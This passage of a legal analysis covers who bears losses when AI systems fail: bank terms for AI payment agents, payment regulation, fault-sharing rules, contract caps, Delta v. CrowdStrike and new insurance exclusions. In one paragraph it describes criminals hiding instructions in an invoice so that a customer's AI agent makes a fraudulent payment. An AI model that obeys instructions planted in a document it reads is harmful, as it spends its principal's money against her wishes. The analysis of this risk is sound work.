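Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) treats instructions from a customer's AI agent as authorised even if they conflict with what the customer told the agent, and Citibank takes on no duty to investigate. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes similar terms that Wells Fargo introduced on 24 November, with an exception for statutory consumer protection. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who should be liable, and that it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

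Whether federal law overrides these terms depends on the meaning of "unauthorized". Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer is generally not unauthorized if the consumer gave her password or other means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, therefore warns that the usual limit on consumers' losses may not apply when AI agents are involved. That reading seems strong when a customer gives an agent her password and it misunderstands her. She could argue that the rule was written for people, who can be sued, and that software is not a "person". But if the agent is only a tool, the bank can reply that the customer made the payment herself.

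She might do better under the part of the rules that requires banks to correct errors. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that these errors include an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorised one. The bank would answer that it carried out exactly the instruction it received.

Liability is harder to determine when a criminal hijacks a customer's AI agent. If the criminal steals the agent's stored password and logs in, the customer can argue that this is ordinary theft. If the criminal instead hides instructions in an invoice, the agent itself makes the payment, using access the customer willingly gave it. Both are fraud, but the second resembles a payment the customer was tricked into making, and American law usually leaves her to bear that loss. Courts have not yet settled the question, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports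 that lawyers expect litigation.

Business customers have less statutory protection than consumers, but a bank cannot decide every issue through its terms. Citibank's agreement has customers accept that its security procedure is commercially reasonable. Under Article 4A a judge decides that, so the customer's acceptance is at most evidence. A business could argue that a procedure designed for people is unreasonable if the bank knows that AI agents are using it and asks for no extra confirmation of large or unusual payments.

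The customer could also sue the agent's developer. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, quoted by The Korea Daily, thinks developers should be responsible for accidents. The developer controls the agent's design and could require confirmation before each payment. Hong reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank that lets customers trade through AI assistants, requires customers to approve every trade and prevents the assistants from withdrawing money. A developer that omitted a confirmation step would be an obvious defendant, but its contract may exclude liability, and the economic loss rule blocks most claims outside contract. An American customer might argue that a developer that issues its own credentials for accessing her account is providing a payment service under federal rules and would therefore have some of a bank's duties.

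### The regulators' position

American regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI in finance. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to make customers liable for what AI agents do. This could lead to closer supervision and force banks to change their new terms.

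Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also relies mainly on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' cautious approach and asked the regulator for practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. Liability for a mistaken payment by an AI agent would depend on whether the customer had consented to it under the Payment Services Regulations. If the agent's provider is an authorised payment initiation service, which makes payments from customers' bank accounts at their request, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. If the customer gave the agent her password, the bank may argue that she consented or was grossly negligent. The reimbursement scheme covers fraud, so it is unlikely to help with a mistake that involves none.

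## Dividing the loss: shared fault, contracts and insurance

A customer who gives her password to an AI agent, or a patient who ignores a letter calling him back for another scan, may be partly to blame for the loss that follows. In England and most American states, the court reduces the damages by the claimant's share of the fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee traces that state's rule to a section of the Civil Code that makes people liable for their carelessness except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused the injury. A Californian who is 70% at fault can still recover 30% of the loss. Many other states give nothing to a claimant who is more than half to blame, and a few, including Alabama and Virginia, still reject most negligence claims by anyone who was careless at all.

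When dividing fault, courts generally don't count the patient's conduct that led to the need for treatment. If the man with the missed brain bleed fell because he was drunk, the hospital still had to read his scan properly.

### Who pays the missing defendant's share

Suppose he did nothing wrong and a jury values his injury at $1,000,000. It puts 50% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the developer and 20% on a hacker nobody can trace. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

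Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the claimant the full amount, so he can collect $1,000,000 from the hospital alone. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so he collects $500,000 from the hospital and $300,000 from the developer, and bears the hacker's $200,000 share himself. England uses joint and several liability when defendants cause the same indivisible injury, while American states are split. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

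Some states combine the two rules. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as care and lost wages, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas a defendant normally owes the full amount only if its share of fault exceeds 50%, so this hospital would owe half, but could owe everything if its share were 51%. Texas defendants can also ask the jury to assign a share of fault to an unidentified criminal.

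A defendant that pays more than its share can claim contribution from the others. If the hospital pays the whole $1,000,000, it can ask the developer for $300,000. Some states leave the hacker's $200,000 with the hospital. Others divide it between the two in proportion to fault, five to three, which raises the developer's share to $375,000. English judges order whatever contribution is "just and equitable" under a 1978 statute, and the hospital normally has two years to claim it.

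If the developer settles early for $100,000, some states subtract that sum from what the hospital owes. Others subtract the developer's whole 30% share, or $300,000, which leaves the patient $200,000 short of full compensation.

### When the missing party meant to do harm

Juries often assign a deliberate criminal far more than 20% of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar over its poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, and a California appeal court held that the bar owed only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering, matching its share of the fault. If jurors assigned 80% of the fault to the hacker in a state with several liability, our patient would recover $200,000.

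Other courts refuse to compare carelessness with intent. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man outside a Florida shop, and the state's Supreme Court would not let the careless defendants reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. A 2023 statute reversed this rule for many claims against property owners. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment offers another solution, which makes a defendant that failed to guard against a specific crime pay the criminal's share as well as its own.

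| Rule | Most the hospital can owe | Most the developer can owe | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, with a share for the hacker | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Several liability, leaving the hacker out | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, but the hospital answers for the hacker | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
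| California, if $600,000 of the loss is economic | $800,000 | $720,000 | $920,000 |

The Restatement's approach makes the most sense for attacks on machine learning systems. If the hospital's carelessness was letting a hacker in, it seems odd for the hospital to pay less the worse the hacker behaved. The rule is also fair to a developer that had no duty to secure the hospital's archive.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

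Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so it includes systems that read scans as well as chatbots.

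The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The developer of the scan reader could therefore argue that the radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway, or that the hospital should have retested the tool. It couldn't argue that nobody is responsible because the tool learned by itself to ignore small bleeds.

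The statute doesn't impose strict liability, so the patient must still prove negligence or a defect. It bars defendants from arguing that "the model did this by itself", but apparently lets them argue that "we could not have foreseen what the model would do", and a competent lawyer can recast the first argument as the second. The statute does stop the companies involved from all escaping liability by blaming the software. Since AI is neither a person nor an entity, a jury presumably can't assign it a percentage of the fault either.

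### Contract terms that move the loss

Between the companies, the contract usually matters more than a jury's view of who was at fault. It often contains warranties about the product, indemnities against outsiders' claims, and a disclaimer that removes promises, including those the law would otherwise imply. A cap limits what one party can owe the other, often to a year's fees, and usually comes with a clause excluding consequential losses, such as lost profits.

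Suppliers' warranties tend to be vague. For example, the security company CrowdStrike typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and materially match its online documentation. It generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe intellectual property. A hospital with terms like these would have to find a statement about accuracy in the documentation to show that an inaccurate system breached the warranty, and it would have no indemnity against an injured patient's claim.

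In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, the dispute over faulty tax software, the supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 and the council lost about £1.3 million. The court found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier carried £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a limit of about £100,000 against a claim for £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract.

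The ban on excluding liability for injury protects the patient more than the hospital. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a careless excavator driver killed a man. The Court of Appeal enforced a contract term that passed liability from one company to another, because the man's widow could recover damages either way.

American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which many courts apply to software, a disclaimer of the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use must mention merchantability and, if written, be conspicuous. A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, but rarely does so for a company that had its own lawyers. Such a company has a better chance of avoiding the cap by arguing gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher allegedly ignored signals from a Manhattan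 skyscraper, and fire spread through several floors. New York's highest court held that a contract can't limit liability for conduct that reckless.

### The deployer in the middle

In this example, the hospital has paid the patient $1,000,000 under joint and several liability. Its fair claim against the developer is $300,000, but their contract caps all claims at one year's fees, which are $120,000. English law lets an express term limit contribution claims. If this cap does so, the hospital bears $880,000 of a loss for which it was half to blame. If the cap is a total for the year, the hospital can recover nothing more from the developer for a second patient injured that year.

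A bank that must refund its customers by statute can face the same gap, because its supplier never made that promise to anyone.

The patient did not sign the contract, so the cap does not bind him. He can sue the developer directly for the full amount, and the hospital may hope that he does. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it would have to repay whatever the developer paid him. The American Medical Association wants to restrict indemnities of this kind, among other clauses.

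A hospital with bargaining power should ask for a separate, much higher liability cap for injuries to patients. It should also ask for proof that the developer has insurance to match, because even an unlimited indemnity is worth very little from a start-up with no money. Under the new EU product liability directive, a small company that makes a software component can agree with the manufacturer using it that the manufacturer will not seek to recover from the small company what it pays to injured people.

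### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The main current test of a liability cap in a software case is Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike, which is not about machine learning. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released an ordinary configuration update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. It sued in Georgia that October.

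The 2022 contract between Delta and CrowdStrike limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages. NBC Philadelphia reports that CrowdStrike accused Delta of presenting a contract dispute as a tort claim to get around those terms. Delta alleges gross negligence. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), Delta says that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta also says it had opted out of automatic updates, which would make the installation a computer trespass.

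In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed, along with a narrowed fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. But Delta's general arguments for damages beyond what the contract allows did not persuade the judge. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling suggests that the cap will hold. That reads a little too much into a decision on whether the case could continue, though the ruling is not encouraging for Delta. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to stay in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

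The parties were still exchanging evidence as of CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, the latest status on record. A federal judge dismissed a class action by passengers against CrowdStrike in June 2025, holding that federal airline law preempted it, and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026.

A hospital could make both of Delta's arguments. Replacing a model without testing the new one on a single known scan looks like gross negligence, which in Georgia means lacking even the care that a careless person would take. A developer that tested on thousands of scans but missed one make of scanner was at most ordinarily negligent, and its liability cap would probably still apply. A hospital that had switched off automatic updates but received a new model anyway could argue trespass.

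### Insurers' new AI exclusions

Whether a claimant can collect on a judgment often depends on the defendant's insurance. Until recently, many liability policies covered AI unintentionally, because they did not exclude it. The law firm Fenwick compares this "silent" cover to the early days of cyber insurance, before insurers excluded cyber risk from other policies and began selling separate cover for it.

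Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The first removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third, which matters most to developers, removes products cover for injury and damage.

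Insurers and policyholders could dispute whether these exclusions apply to a scan reader. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes a trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could argue that an alert is a response. The hospital or developer would reply that a score of 0.31 is a classification, not generated content, and courts usually interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer. The definition plainly includes a chatbot or a payment agent built on a language model.

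The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material was generated by AI. A fund manager whose policy contains that exclusion could have no cover for a claim like VWM's against Tyndaris.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption of some version, but says harsh exclusions could drive customers away and some insurers may prefer to charge extra. As of July, no leading case had interpreted the exclusions.

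The patient could lose out if the developer is small, has few assets and has an insurance policy that excludes the claim. He then could not collect the developer's $300,000 share or the hacker's $200,000 share. In a state with several liability, he would collect only $500,000 of his $1,000,000.

### Policies for AI failures

Insurers have also begun to sell policies that expressly cover AI, according to *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, April 2026). Armilla, a Canadian company, launched an early one with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. It can pay for legal claims when a model performs well below the level measured at the start, which is roughly what happened when the scan reader fell from 94% to 81%.

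A deployer can insure its own losses as well as its liability to others, but it may have to sue its insurer to be paid. United Airlines is suing Homesite over a $5 million share of its losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and says its seven other cyber insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, holds the best-known medical policy. In October 2025 the state agreed to suspend certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before these go to a pharmacy and review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they sample 5–10% a month.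 Injured patients keep all their legal remedies against the company, which must protect the state offices involved from claims. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but has no clause requiring malpractice insurance.

Doctronic says it has such insurance anyway, describing it as a unique policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). A policy can't set that standard, because a court decides which one applies. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says it is unclear whether the company has the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription would have. No court has considered the question. If a judge treated a wrong renewal as a product defect, a policy written for professional negligence might not pay.

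The patient might also sue the doctor whose name is on the prescription. Utah has agreed not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names to the AI's renewals, but that promise doesn't stop a malpractice claim.
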